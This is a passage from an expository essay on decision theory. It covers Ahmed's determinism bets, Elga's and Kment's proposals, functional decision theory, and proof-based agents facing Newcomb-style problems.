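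Leslie thinks that vivid cases should overcome this resistance. He imagines sitting opposite a screen on which a replica has copied his every gesture for hours. Each of them has two buttons. If both press the first, he gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if both press the second, he gets a million. Whatever the replica does, pressing the first button adds a thousand minutes, but Leslie doubts that anyone in his chair would press it. He then replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and usually succeeds in imitating him. The same table of four outcomes seems to favour the first button, yet pressing it would plainly be a mistake. A causal theorist agrees about the actor, who chooses in response to what Leslie does, but would still press the first button in front of the replica, because the replica's choice is not a response to Leslie's.

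## What if the laws of nature guarantee the match, with no predictor at all?

Newcomb's predictor and Leslie's replica both have to match the chooser's choice. Arif Ahmed devised bets in which nobody predicts anything, because the terms of the bet and the laws of nature guarantee the match. These bets rely on determinism, the view that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens at all other times. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), Ahmed argues that under CDT, a person should take a bet she is certain to lose when she could take one she is certain to win.

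### A bet on the past

A chooser must either raise her arm or keep it down. Either way she is betting on a proposition, Q, that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that she keeps her arm down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives these payoffs:

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise arm** | $10 | −$1 |
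| **Keep arm down** | $1 | −$10 |

She knows that she can't influence the laws or yesterday's events. Suppose she is also certain of determinism. (Ahmed requires only high confidence, but certainty simplifies the case.) Then yesterday's state and the laws guarantee whichever act she performs, so Q is true if and only if she keeps her arm down. She loses $1 if she raises it and wins $1 if she doesn't, so according to EDT she should keep it down.

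CDT holds Q fixed. If q is her probability that Q is true,

U(raising) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(keeping it down) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Raising her arm dominates, and CDT values it $9 above keeping it down for every value of q. If she thinks both acts are equally likely, CDT values raising her arm at $4.50, even though she knows that doing so will lose her $1. As she becomes surer that she will raise it, that value falls to −$1, but the value of keeping it down falls to −$10, so CDT gives her no reason to change her mind.

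CDT's recommendation depends on how the bet is settled. A bookmaker who believed in determinism could ignore yesterday and look only at her arm, collecting $1 if it is up and paying $1 if it is down. Raising it would then cause her loss, and CDT would recommend keeping it down. The same money changes hands as before, but now the payoff depends causally on her arm. For CDT to recommend the losing bet, the payment must depend on Q by some route that doesn't pass through her act, or she must simply care whether Q is true.

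### Outcomes that the laws exclude

Newcomb's predictor could have been wrong without breaking any law of nature, unless it is infallible in Craig's stronger sense. But in Ahmed's bet, the chooser can win $10 only by raising her arm when yesterday's state of the world and the laws guarantee that she won't. She knows the set-up, so she can rule that outcome out, whereas a predictor's good record only makes a mismatch improbable.

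On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, there is still a sense in which she would have won $10. The nearest world where she raises her arm has the same past as ours until shortly before her act, when a small "miracle" breaks our laws. If Q is true, she collects the $10 in that world, so the counterfactual is true, but only because of a world with different laws.

A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that one-boxing would have left her with nothing. Someone who raises her arm and loses $1 can similarly say that Q was false, so keeping it down would have cost her $10. But if determinism is true, Q is true whenever the arm stays down, so nobody can lose $10 by keeping it down.

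The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's intuition about this bet, and thinks Ahmed's first presentation of it biases the reader. In that version, the bet is on the claim that the past causes her to lower her hand. That claim implies that she will lower it, so it isn't clear that its truth is outside her control. Kment's wording drops the causal verb, but Q still implies that she keeps her arm down. Someone who thinks that keeping it down is up to her might therefore doubt that Q is beyond her influence, even though neither yesterday's state nor the laws are within it.

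### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's companion case needs no proposition about the past. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a scientist finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She is almost certain that it does. She has only to write the conclusion, endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right. Plainly she should endorse it. Yet with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, whenever she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. There are two ways in which endorsing it could be right:

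1. L is true and she endorses it. In the nearest world where she denies it, the past is the same but her act is different. Two worlds that obey L and share a past can't differ later, so L is false in that world and her denial would have been correct.
2. She in fact denies L, but L is true in the nearest world where she endorses it. That world shares our past, so if L were true here too, she would have endorsed it here. She didn't, so L is false and her denial is correct.

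She is therefore at least as likely to be right by denying L as by endorsing it, however good her evidence for L, and more likely if she gives some probability to L being false whatever she does. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines a colleague asking why she denied a theory she believes. She would have to answer that, given her denial, L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she had no way of being right.

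All four combinations of act and truth value are possible in this bet. The problem is that the miracle makes the truth of L vary with her act. One repair is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, so that if she had acted differently, the early universe would have been slightly different. This gives the expected answer in both of Ahmed's bets, but Schwarz shows how to construct a new bet as a counterexample. Suppose God has told her that the early universe was in a state which, given L, guarantees that she lowers her arm. Lowering her arm affirms what God told her, but under the revised theory she should raise it, which denies what God told her.

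Schwarz also considers a bet on the conjunction of L and that early state. If she raises her arm to deny the conjunction, she must be right, because the conjunction, if true, would have made her lower her arm. EDT therefore favours the denial too, despite her strong evidence for both parts. Schwarz takes this to suggest that we shouldn't evaluate an act by looking at the possible situations in which someone performs it. But an evidential theorist can answer that raising her arm is the only bet she can't lose, and that she had the same reason to keep it down in Ahmed's bet on the past.

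### Elga's two cases

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that causal theorists can't get all these cases right by finding a better way of supposing an act, because no way of supposing delivers both of the two verdicts they want. His proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected outcome on the supposition that the agent performs it. "Supposition" can mean anything that yields ordinary probabilities and makes the act certain. EDT and the main versions of CDT meet these conditions.

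The chooser thinks L is more likely true than false, and must decide whether to raise her hand. In the first case she is betting on the laws, and raising her hand endorses L. The expected verdict is that she should raise it. In the second, the Newcomb case, she cares about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, given L, guarantees that she raises her hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount M to her, and not raising her hand is worth a small amount T. The expected verdict is that she should not raise it, because she can't influence H and so not raising her hand dominates, just as two-boxing does.

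Let α be the probability that H and L are both true, supposing she raises her hand. Let β be the probability that H is true and L false, supposing she doesn't.

1. If she raises her hand and L is true, H must be true as well. So α is her probability of winning the bet on the laws by raising her hand.
2. If she doesn't raise it, she wins when L is false, which has a probability of at least β. For raising it to be better, α must be greater than β.
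3. In the Newcomb case, H has a probability of at least α supposing she raises her hand. Supposing she doesn't, its probability is exactly β, because H and L together would have made her raise it.
4. Not raising it must be better however large M is compared with T. This requires H to be no more probable supposing she raises her hand than supposing she doesn't, so α can't be greater than β.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other. A causal theorist must give up one of the two verdicts or abandon causal decision theory altogether, and Elga, himself a causal theorist, admits that he would rather not choose. He mentions the option of letting context determine what the chooser holds fixed, which would be the laws in a bet about the laws and the past in a bet about the past. But it is hard to say what the chooser should hold fixed when a single decision involves both.

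In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies that the two cases may involve different probabilities by the time you act. Under CDT, an act's value can depend on how likely you think you are to perform it, and the prizes affect that estimate. Suppose a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. If you start out 75 percent sure that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As you settle on staying, you become surer that the $10 is in Hoboken.

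In the second problem, the prizes are different. The predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going leaves you $5 better off whatever she predicted, but as you set off, you become surer that the $20 isn't there. You start both problems with the same probabilities but end with different ones. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of final probabilities supports both of his verdicts. If you face both of Elga's cases at once, their prizes combine into a new problem in which neither act has to dominate.

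This reply is not enough on its own. With Lewis's counterfactuals, denying L is at least as good as endorsing it whatever the scientist's probabilities are, so deliberating won't make endorsing it better. Fusco therefore needs another way of supposing an act in that case, one that leaves the probability of L unchanged. She denies that her defence has to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. The reply also doesn't help with Ahmed's bet on the past, where raising the arm remains $9 better however q changes.

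### Is it a decision at all?

Other causal theorists exclude these cases from decision theory. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that a chooser who faces an infallible predictor can't consistently think both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, answer that by that reasoning, someone who believes in determinism could never make a decision, since she always thinks the past and the laws allow only one act.

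In 2016 James Joyce, another causal theorist, made the narrower claim that if every state in someone's decision table entails an act, she is working out what she will do rather than deciding. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, by contrast, can consider rain and no rain, neither of which entails what she will do. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a bet between two acts. The first loses $100 on one hypothesis and pays $200 on another, and both hypotheses guarantee that she chooses it. The second pays $100 on a third hypothesis, which guarantees that she chooses the second, and nothing otherwise. Someone almost certain of the $100 loss should choose the second act, and someone almost certain of the $200 gain shouldn't. But if Joyce is right, neither is making a decision, so decision theory doesn't apply to either choice.

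Joyce also suggested that when a chooser isn't sure that determinism is true, she should consider only the possibilities in which it is false. Kment applies this to a choice between two bets. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should take the second bet because it pays $1 more if determinism is false, even if she is almost sure that determinism is true.

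### Crossing out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson keep the case within decision theory and change the calculation. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. Cross out every combination of act and state that the chooser knows would break a law of nature.
2. For each act, redistribute her probability over the states that remain.
3. Calculate expected value as CDT does.

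In the bet on the past, she crosses out the outcomes in which she wins $10 by raising her arm or loses $10 by keeping it down. Raising it is then worth −$1 and keeping it down $1. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, she doesn't know which outcome the laws forbid, even if she believes in determinism, so she crosses out nothing and still takes both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson regard the theory as causal because she crosses out an outcome when the laws forbid it, and never merely because her act is evidence against it.

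Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure the chooser must be that an outcome would break a law before she crosses it out. If she must be certain, a chooser who is 99 percent sure should cross out nothing and raise her arm. If high confidence or knowledge is enough, she may keep her arm down.

Their theory doesn't solve the problem of the bet on the laws. To solve it, Williamson and Sandgren propose adding impossible worlds to Lewis's account. In the nearest world where the scientist acts differently, the past and the laws are both the same as ours, although together they rule out what she does. She would then be right to endorse L exactly when L is true. Schwarz had raised the difficulty that L, the past and the act together imply a contradiction, and it is unclear what value to give a contradictory outcome.

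Kment objects that the two bets should have a single solution, and that combining these repairs still fails in a further case. Someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 60 percent chance of tails. An agent who raises her arm wins $1 if Q is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if Q is true and the coin landed tails. Q is false if she raises her arm, so she then wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40 percent chance. Q is true if she keeps it down, which gives her a 60 percent chance. But winning and losing are both consistent with the laws whichever she does, so on Kment's reading the selective theory excludes nothing and recommends raising her arm.

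### Kment's weighted theory

In Kment's view, a chooser should value an act by what would follow from it if all the facts her decision doesn't causally affect stayed as they are. These include the laws, the past (unless causation can run backwards) and any later events that her decision doesn't influence. Since she doesn't know all these facts, she averages over what they might be, assuming that they allow the act.

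The reason for this assumption is that the chooser should defer to a version of herself who knew all the facts her choice doesn't affect. If those facts ruled out an act, her better-informed self couldn't say what would follow from it without pretending that some of those facts were different. So when the chooser evaluates an act, she sets aside the possibilities that rule it out.

If the unaffected facts settle what she does, they allow an act only if she in fact performs it. Assuming that they allow it then amounts to assuming that she performs it, which is how EDT proceeds. If they leave both acts open, assuming that they allow one tells her nothing new, and the calculation is the same as CDT's. The value of an act A is therefore a weighted average:

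U(A) = P(settled | A allowed) × V(A | settled) + P(open | A allowed) × C(A | open)

"Settled" means that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, and "open" means that they don't. V is the value EDT assigns, and C is the value CDT assigns.

In the bet on the past, she is certain that her act is settled, so she uses EDT's values and keeps her arm down. In the bet on the laws, she should normally endorse L, but Kment describes an exception in which she divides her credence among three cases: 60 percent that L is true and guarantees that she denies it, 10 percent that L is true and guarantees that she endorses it, and 30 percent that L is false and the laws are indeterministic, leaving her a one in seven chance of endorsing it. To evaluate endorsing L, she sets aside the case in which L guarantees that she denies it, and the probability that L is true is then 10 in 40, or a quarter.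 To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the case in which L guarantees that she endorses it, and the probability that L is false is then 30 in 90, or a third. So she should deny L, although she is 70 percent sure that it is true.

Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but an evidential theorist can object to it the way one-boxers object to CDT. With these numbers, 70 percent of people who endorse L will be right, compared with 30 percent of those who deny it.

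### One box or two under Kment's theory

For Newcomb's problem, take an accuracy of 0.99 and a chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The values depend on how likely she thinks it is that the unaffected facts settle her choice:

| Probability that her choice is settled | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **0.1** | $525,789 | $475,211 |
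| **1** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the middle row, EDT's values have a weight of only about 5 percent, because half of the possibilities in which her choice is settled exclude the act she is evaluating. That weight is still enough to favour one-boxing. With these figures, one-boxing is better once the probability that her choice is settled exceeds about 0.2 percent, so a chooser who assigns determinism even a small probability should take one box.

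On Kment's view, an agent who is certain that the predictor is right should still take both boxes if she is also certain that the facts her choice doesn't affect leave that choice open. But if those facts guarantee that the prediction is correct, they also determine her choice, because the prediction is one of them, and she should take one box. Here physical law provides the guarantee, though a mathematical fact about what a decision procedure outputs might provide one too.

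Kment's theory has a jump of the kind Ahmed criticised for infallible predictors. Suppose the chooser is certain that the past and the laws give one of her acts a chance of 99 percent, then 99.9 percent, and so on. The values of one-boxing and two-boxing stay at $500,000 and $501,000 however close the chance gets to 1. They change to $990,000 and $11,000 only when she becomes certain that the past and the laws settle her choice completely. Kment replies that the advice depends on how likely the million is, assuming that the facts allow the act, and that this probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.99 for one-boxing. This explains the jump, but it will persuade only those who already agree that acts should be evaluated on that assumption.

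The theory also applies to Joe, Nozick's would-be academic. Suppose 90 percent of academics and 10 percent of athletes in his position have his father's disease. With Nozick's payoffs, an academic career has a value of −8 under EDT and an athletic one has a value of 83, while the academic career is still better under CDT. If Joe is certain of determinism, then on Kment's theory he should use EDT's values and become an athlete, which is the reasoning Nozick thought wild.

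## What if the prediction and the choice are outputs of the same computation?

Mathematics can tie a prediction to a choice as firmly as a law of nature can. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If a predictor computes the result of the chooser's decision procedure, and she then follows that procedure, the prediction matches her choice for the same reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the calculators to explain why they would take one box. Yudkowsky had prepared the argument in 2010 by distinguishing two ways a payoff can depend on an agent.

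### Payoffs that depend on actions and payoffs that depend on decisions

*Timeless Decision Theory* classifies decision problems by their mechanism, the step-by-step method for working out what each agent receives. In an action-determined problem, such as the touch-sensitive boxes, the mechanism uses nothing about the agent except actions she has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, it may also use her decision-type, meaning what she chooses in a decision she faces earlier or later in the problem. The mechanism in Newcomb's problem uses her decision-type twice. At 7 a.m. the predictor puts the million in the opaque box if she is the sort of person who will take only that box, and at 8 a.m. the same fact about her determines which boxes she takes.

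Any action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because we can replace "what she did" with "what she chooses in that decision". The reverse isn't true, since at 7 a.m. she hasn't done anything yet. A problem can still be decision-determined if the mechanism includes chance. For example, if the predictor has a 90 percent chance of filling the box for people who will one-box, two people who make the same choice may receive different amounts, but the problem is still decision-determined.

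A record of payoffs can't establish that a problem is decision-determined. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. But people with one of two genotypes would be ill for only a day after taking B, and by coincidence none of them ever took it. The record contains one payoff for each choice, as the short table does, but the payoff also depends on genes. People who know they have that genotype would be foolish to take A.

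Nozick's original problem doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition either, because its rule against coin-flippers makes the payoff depend on how people decide. Yudkowsky drops the rule and assumes the predictor is equally reliable for every method of deciding. If the predictor is also perfect, the short table correctly gives the payoff for each decision-type, though a causal theorist will deny that it gives the payoff for each action.

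### Is it fair to reward a decision that nobody has made yet?

Causal theorists complain that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky compares it with a prejudiced predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves their boxes empty whatever they will choose. Their losses don't count against Q, since no choice could have prevented them. But Newcomb's predictor ignores how people reach their decisions. Someone who one-boxes because that option comes first in the alphabet also gets the million. The followers of any theory that recommends one-boxing therefore earn more than the followers of any theory that recommends two-boxing, and causal theorists know this in advance.

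A causal theorist can grant all of this and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky quotes a 1999 book by James Joyce in which a character called Rachel does so. Rachel wishes she were the type of person the predictor expects to refuse the thousand, because she would then have had better options. Given the options she has, she thinks taking the thousand is the only reasonable choice. She treats her decision-type as a fixed fact about herself, like a gene.

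Yudkowsky rejects the comparison with a gene because an agent's decision-type is whatever she ends up deciding, and her knowledge of the problem can influence that decision. He describes an agent, Gloria, who works out the payoff for each decision-type and then makes the decision of the type with the highest payoff. No agent does better than Gloria on decision-determined problems whose mechanism she knows. Yudkowsky concludes that a causal agent who expected to face such problems, and who valued CDT only for its results, would want to become like Gloria. He doesn't claim that Gloria's results prove her more rational than Rachel.

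Yudkowsky argues that payoffs for predicted decisions need not be artificial, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man stranded in the desert promises to reward a driver once he is home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the driver wants $100. Paying after the rescue would bring the man nothing more, so a selfish causal agent wouldn't pay, and if the driver can tell this from his face, the driver leaves him there. The driver only wants to make a profit and has no interest in rewarding irrationality.

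Real drivers judge character imperfectly, and some honest people blush. Yudkowsky therefore calls the real situation "decision-contaminated" rather than strictly decision-determined. He thinks that even a dependence of 0.0001 on a person's decision-type makes CDT's calculation wrong. But the mistake needn't change the advice. In Newcomb's problem, raising the chance of the million by 0.0001 is worth $100, less than the $1,000 a one-boxer gives up.

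### Supposing that a calculation had a different result

FDT replaces the decision-type with a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action, and it treats a decision process as an implementation of that function. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares call their behaviour subjunctively dependent on that function, meaning that both would behave differently if its output were different. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays depends on it causally, and would also have written something else if the sum had come out differently. A distant calculator doing the same sum would also have displayed something else, but it does not depend causally on the one in Paris. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in either way.

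The predictor can use an accurate model of the chooser's function instead of running the function itself, and the model can leave out most of the person. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares imagines Omicron, who can't work out what a person will draw but can easily work out whether that person will one-box. Soares finds it odd to say that the box is full because he, the whole person, takes one box. He prefers to say that it is full because his algorithm one-boxes, and that Omicron examined a different instance of that algorithm.

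We can write the difference from CDT in the structural equations used earlier. Let f be the output of the chooser's decision function, with a := f for her action and p := f for a perfect prediction. As before, CDT intervenes on a and leaves p as it was. FDT intervenes on f, which changes both. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(V | do(f = a))

where V is the payoff and "do" marks an intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the case of a predictor with an accuracy of 0.99:

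1. Suppose the function returns one-boxing. The chooser takes one box, which is full with a probability of 0.99, so the value is $990,000.
2. Suppose it returns two-boxing. The opaque box is full with a probability of 0.01, so the value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or $11,000.
3. The first value is higher, so she takes one box.

These are also EDT's values, but FDT reaches them because the prediction depends on the output that the chooser is about to produce. Once she is nearly sure that she will one-box, she is also nearly sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't take the thousand as well, because imagining herself two-boxing means imagining her function returning a different output, and the predictor's model would then have returned it too. They add that no signal needs to travel into the past.

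Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) object that the dominance argument for two-boxing changes the action while keeping the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining a calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. But a faulty calculator could show 3159, and we can sensibly ask what would happen if it did. A causal decision theorist can say she is asking the same sort of question when she asks what would happen if her hand moved differently. The comparison therefore explains why FDT recommends taking one box, but it doesn't refute her case for taking both.

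### A predictor that reads a sign

A predictor can be equally accurate without modelling anyone's decision. Suppose it tests players for a gene that they can't observe in themselves, and the result matches their choice 99 percent of the time. EDT still recommends one-boxing. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because supposing that a player's function had a different output doesn't change her genes or the test result, so the box is equally likely to be full either way.

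| How the million gets into the box | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The predictor models her decision function** | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| **The predictor tests for a gene linked to her choice** | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| **The predictor waits and watches her choose** | One box | One box | One box |

The CDT entry for the predictor that models her assumes she is sure that she isn't the model herself. If she might be the model, her choice could cause the predictor to fill the box, which could give a causal theorist a reason to take only one.

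Under FDT, Joe can become an academic even though he fears that a taste for academic work is a sign of his father's disease, because the disease doesn't depend on the output of his decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating this case differently from Newcomb's problem with a test that causal theorists can apply. If a causal theorist could bind herself before the predictor examined her, she would bind herself to one-box, because this would cause the predictor to expect it. She wouldn't bother to bind herself against an action that is only a symptom of a disease, since binding can't remove the disease.

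Whether a sign is inside or outside the body makes no difference under FDT. If deciding to keep the thousand makes someone blush before the predictor looks, her blush depends on her decision, and FDT takes that into account. Many predictors would combine several methods. Suppose the predictor models her function correctly with probability m and otherwise uses something that doesn't depend on it. The threshold from Bostrom's case then applies to m, so under FDT she should one-box if m exceeds one in a thousand.

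FDT and EDT recommend different choices in an example that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, even though a predictor models the chooser. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay when she gets the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. So once the letter arrives, the house is free of termites if and only if she pays.

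EDT recommends paying, since paying proves that the house is sound. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter comes. If her policy is to pay, she loses the million with probability t and pays $1,000 with probability 1 − t, because the letter comes whenever there are no termites. If her policy is to refuse, she loses only the million, with the same probability t. Refusing therefore lowers her expected loss by $1,000(1 − t), and FDT and CDT both recommend it. Her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether there are termites, so FDT doesn't recommend an action just because a good outcome is guaranteed to accompany it.

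### A program that calls the agent twice

Using FDT requires defining what "if the function returned two-boxing" means when the function in fact returns one-boxing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates a similar difficulty with two characters. Alexei can act on his universe from outside and see what happens, but Emmy is part of hers, so it is unclear how to define choosing for her. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a 2010 LessWrong post, gives a small model in which an agent that is part of its universe, like Emmy, does choose.

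The whole world is a deterministic program, world(), that takes no input and returns a payoff. The agent is a smaller program, agent(), that returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. It has access to the source code of both programs. For Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to see which boxes the agent takes. In the bracket notation used for u(a, p), the payoff is

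world() = 1,000,000 × [agent() = 1] + 1,000 × [agent() = 2]

The prediction and the action are both set by calling agent(). A deterministic program without input returns the same value every time, so the two calls can't disagree. The code therefore rules out the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes, regardless of the predictor's skill.

The agent looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". When the search ends, it returns the action A with the highest payoff U that it found. Two such statements are easy to prove by substituting a value into the formula, without examining the agent's code:

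- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

The agent returns 1 and the world program returns 1,000,000.

One of these statements is about an action that the agent doesn't take. In ordinary logic, an "if ... then" statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half says. If the agent could prove that it won't return 2, it could therefore prove that returning 2 would bring any amount at all. A commenter on the post worked out why this doesn't lead the agent astray:

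1. Call the action it returns x and the other action y. Since it chose x, it found no payoff for y higher than the best one for x.
2. Suppose it had proved two different payoffs for y. They can't both be right, so together they would prove that it doesn't return y. A slightly longer proof would then give y any payoff, including one higher than x's.
3. The agent would have found that proof and returned y, but it returned x. So it proved only one payoff for y.
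4. If its system of proof is consistent, it also proved only one payoff for x. The two easy statements are therefore the only ones it found, and it returns 1.

The argument assumes that the length limit leaves room for the slightly longer proof in the second step. The agent can't use this argument to predict itself, because it would first have to prove that its own system of proof is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So the agent can have complete access to its own code and still consider both actions, because it can't prove which one it will take before it takes it.

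### Does the program represent Newcomb's problem?

A valid proof about this program shows only what follows from its code. We need a separate argument to show that the code represents Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor filled a box the day before the choice.

Another commenter on the post gave a good reason for doubt by pointing out that the agent could skip the proofs, replace every call to itself with 1 and then with 2, and pick the better result. Because the formula has only one variable, it describes the touch-sensitive boxes just as well as it describes a predictor.

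A closer model gives the predictor its own program, copy(), which may look quite different from the agent's:

world() = 1,000,000 × [copy() = 1] + 1,000 × [agent() = 2]

If the agent replaces only the calls to agent(), two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever copy() returns. The agent one-boxes only if it can prove that copy() and agent() return the same value. The commenters discussed a version in which the world program doesn't mention the agent by name, so the agent has to infer every dependence. The claim that the prediction matches the choice is then a theorem about two programs, and it would not hold if copy() tested for a gene.

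Even this model can't represent a predictor that is wrong once in a hundred games, unless we add a source of errors. It also requires the agent to know its own source code and have enough time for an enormous search, which the post's author called completely impractical. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of all of it.

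The program also does not settle the dispute between CDT and FDT. One commenter describes evaluating an action by keeping the present state of the world and replacing only the future copy of the agent with one that acts differently. In the first formula, this changes the later call but not the earlier one, so two-boxing is $1,000 better. A causal theorist can accept that the program describes the game accurately and disagree only about which calls to change.

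### Misleading proofs about the action not taken

The 2010 agent searches all the proofs within its limit before it acts. Other ways of acting on proofs can fail badly. Let S be the statement "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000, and if agent() = 1, then world() = 0". Consider an agent that returns 2 if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise returns 1. This agent seems cautious, because it takes both boxes only if it can prove that doing so pays more.

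If the agent found a proof of S, it would return 2 and receive $1,000, which would make the first half of S true. The second half would also be true, because agent() = 1 would be false. So S is true if it is provable, and the proof system can prove this about the agent's code. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. If the agent searches far enough, it finds the proof, takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

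Nothing in the agent's reasoning is false. The statement that one-boxing pays nothing is true only because the agent doesn't one-box, and the agent doesn't one-box because it proved the statement. The 2010 agent avoids this by continuing its search until it has also found the proof that one-boxing pays a million. But someone has to choose a limit on proof length, and the agent won't find useful proofs that exceed it.

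Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on the 2010 post imagines a world program that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if the agent returns 2. An agent might be 99 percent confident of "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and of "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". It returns 2, the world program returns 5, and both statements are true. If we judged the agent's beliefs only by whether they were true, we would find no mistake. We need a standard for what would have happened if it had acted differently, which is what Horgan and Lewis disagreed about.

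### An agent that can simulate its predictor

LessWrong users discuss another difficulty under the name "Agent simulates predictor". The predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor searches for a short proof that the agent will one-box, and puts the million in the box only if it finds one. The agent can run this whole search itself and learn what is in the box before choosing.

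1. Suppose the predictor filled the box. The agent works this out, proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, and takes both. But the predictor had proved that the agent would take one box, and its proofs are reliable, so this can't happen.
2. The box is therefore empty. The agent works this out too, proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing nothing, and takes both boxes.

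The agent ends up with $1,000. A program that always returns 1 without calculating anything gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can prove what the program will do. The agent has won Lewis and Richardson's contest, in which predictor and chooser each try to out-calculate the other, and winning leaves it with $999,000 less than the program gets.

Strictly speaking, the problem isn't decision-determined, because the payoff depends partly on how the agent decides. An agent that one-boxes only after a very long calculation may also find an empty box, since the predictor can't follow its reasoning. The agent could do better by settling on one-boxing before it works out the prediction, as long as the predictor can verify that it has. But the 2010 agent has no reason to stop early, because its rule is to use every proof it can find.

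### Schwarz's objections to supposing a false output

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that functional decision theory (FDT) requires the chooser to suppose something mathematically impossible. If the function returns one-boxing, then "the function returns two-boxing" is false in the same way as "there is a largest prime." Mathematicians make such suppositions in proofs, and they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

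The chooser also needs probabilities under the supposition that the function doesn't return one-boxing. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that it does. Schwarz argues that her probabilities would then violate the laws of probability. He also asks how much else should change, since if FDT had given a different answer in this problem, it might have given different answers in others. Unless the chooser holds those other answers fixed, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of some other act in a different problem.

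Yudkowsky and Soares had conceded much of this. They called the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, and said that working out what depends on a function's output is perhaps its largest open problem. For now, they require a diagram of these dependencies as an input, as CDT requires a causal diagram. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That comparison suits the 2010 agent, which can't prove what it will do before it acts, but it helps less with a chooser who is almost certain that her function returns one-boxing and still has to evaluate two-boxing.

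Schwarz asks why the chooser shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes. Such agents could exist, so she wouldn't be supposing anything impossible. His proposal is close to Yudkowsky's decision-type. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, that she suppose she uses a different function. They replied that she would still have to imagine the predictor's model of her actual function giving a different result. But if she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined that agent and could have predicted her choice correctly without any change in mathematics. Their reply therefore doesn't seem to rule out Schwarz's version.

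### Do followers of FDT do better?

Schwarz also doubts that FDT has the practical advantage its defenders claim. Suppose a blackmailer who is an excellent judge of character demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret, and the victim knows that nothing like this will happen again. FDT advises refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz thinks that this is irrelevant once the demand has arrived and that refusing to pay would be insane. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

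In that situation, a follower of CDT does much better than a follower of FDT. Over a lifetime, the follower of FDT may do better by facing fewer such situations. Schwarz accepts that the lifetime comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but points out that the result depends on the environment. For example, someone might punish every agent that uses FDT. Yudkowsky's fairness argument is an answer to that example, since such a person responds to the agent's theory and not to its decision.

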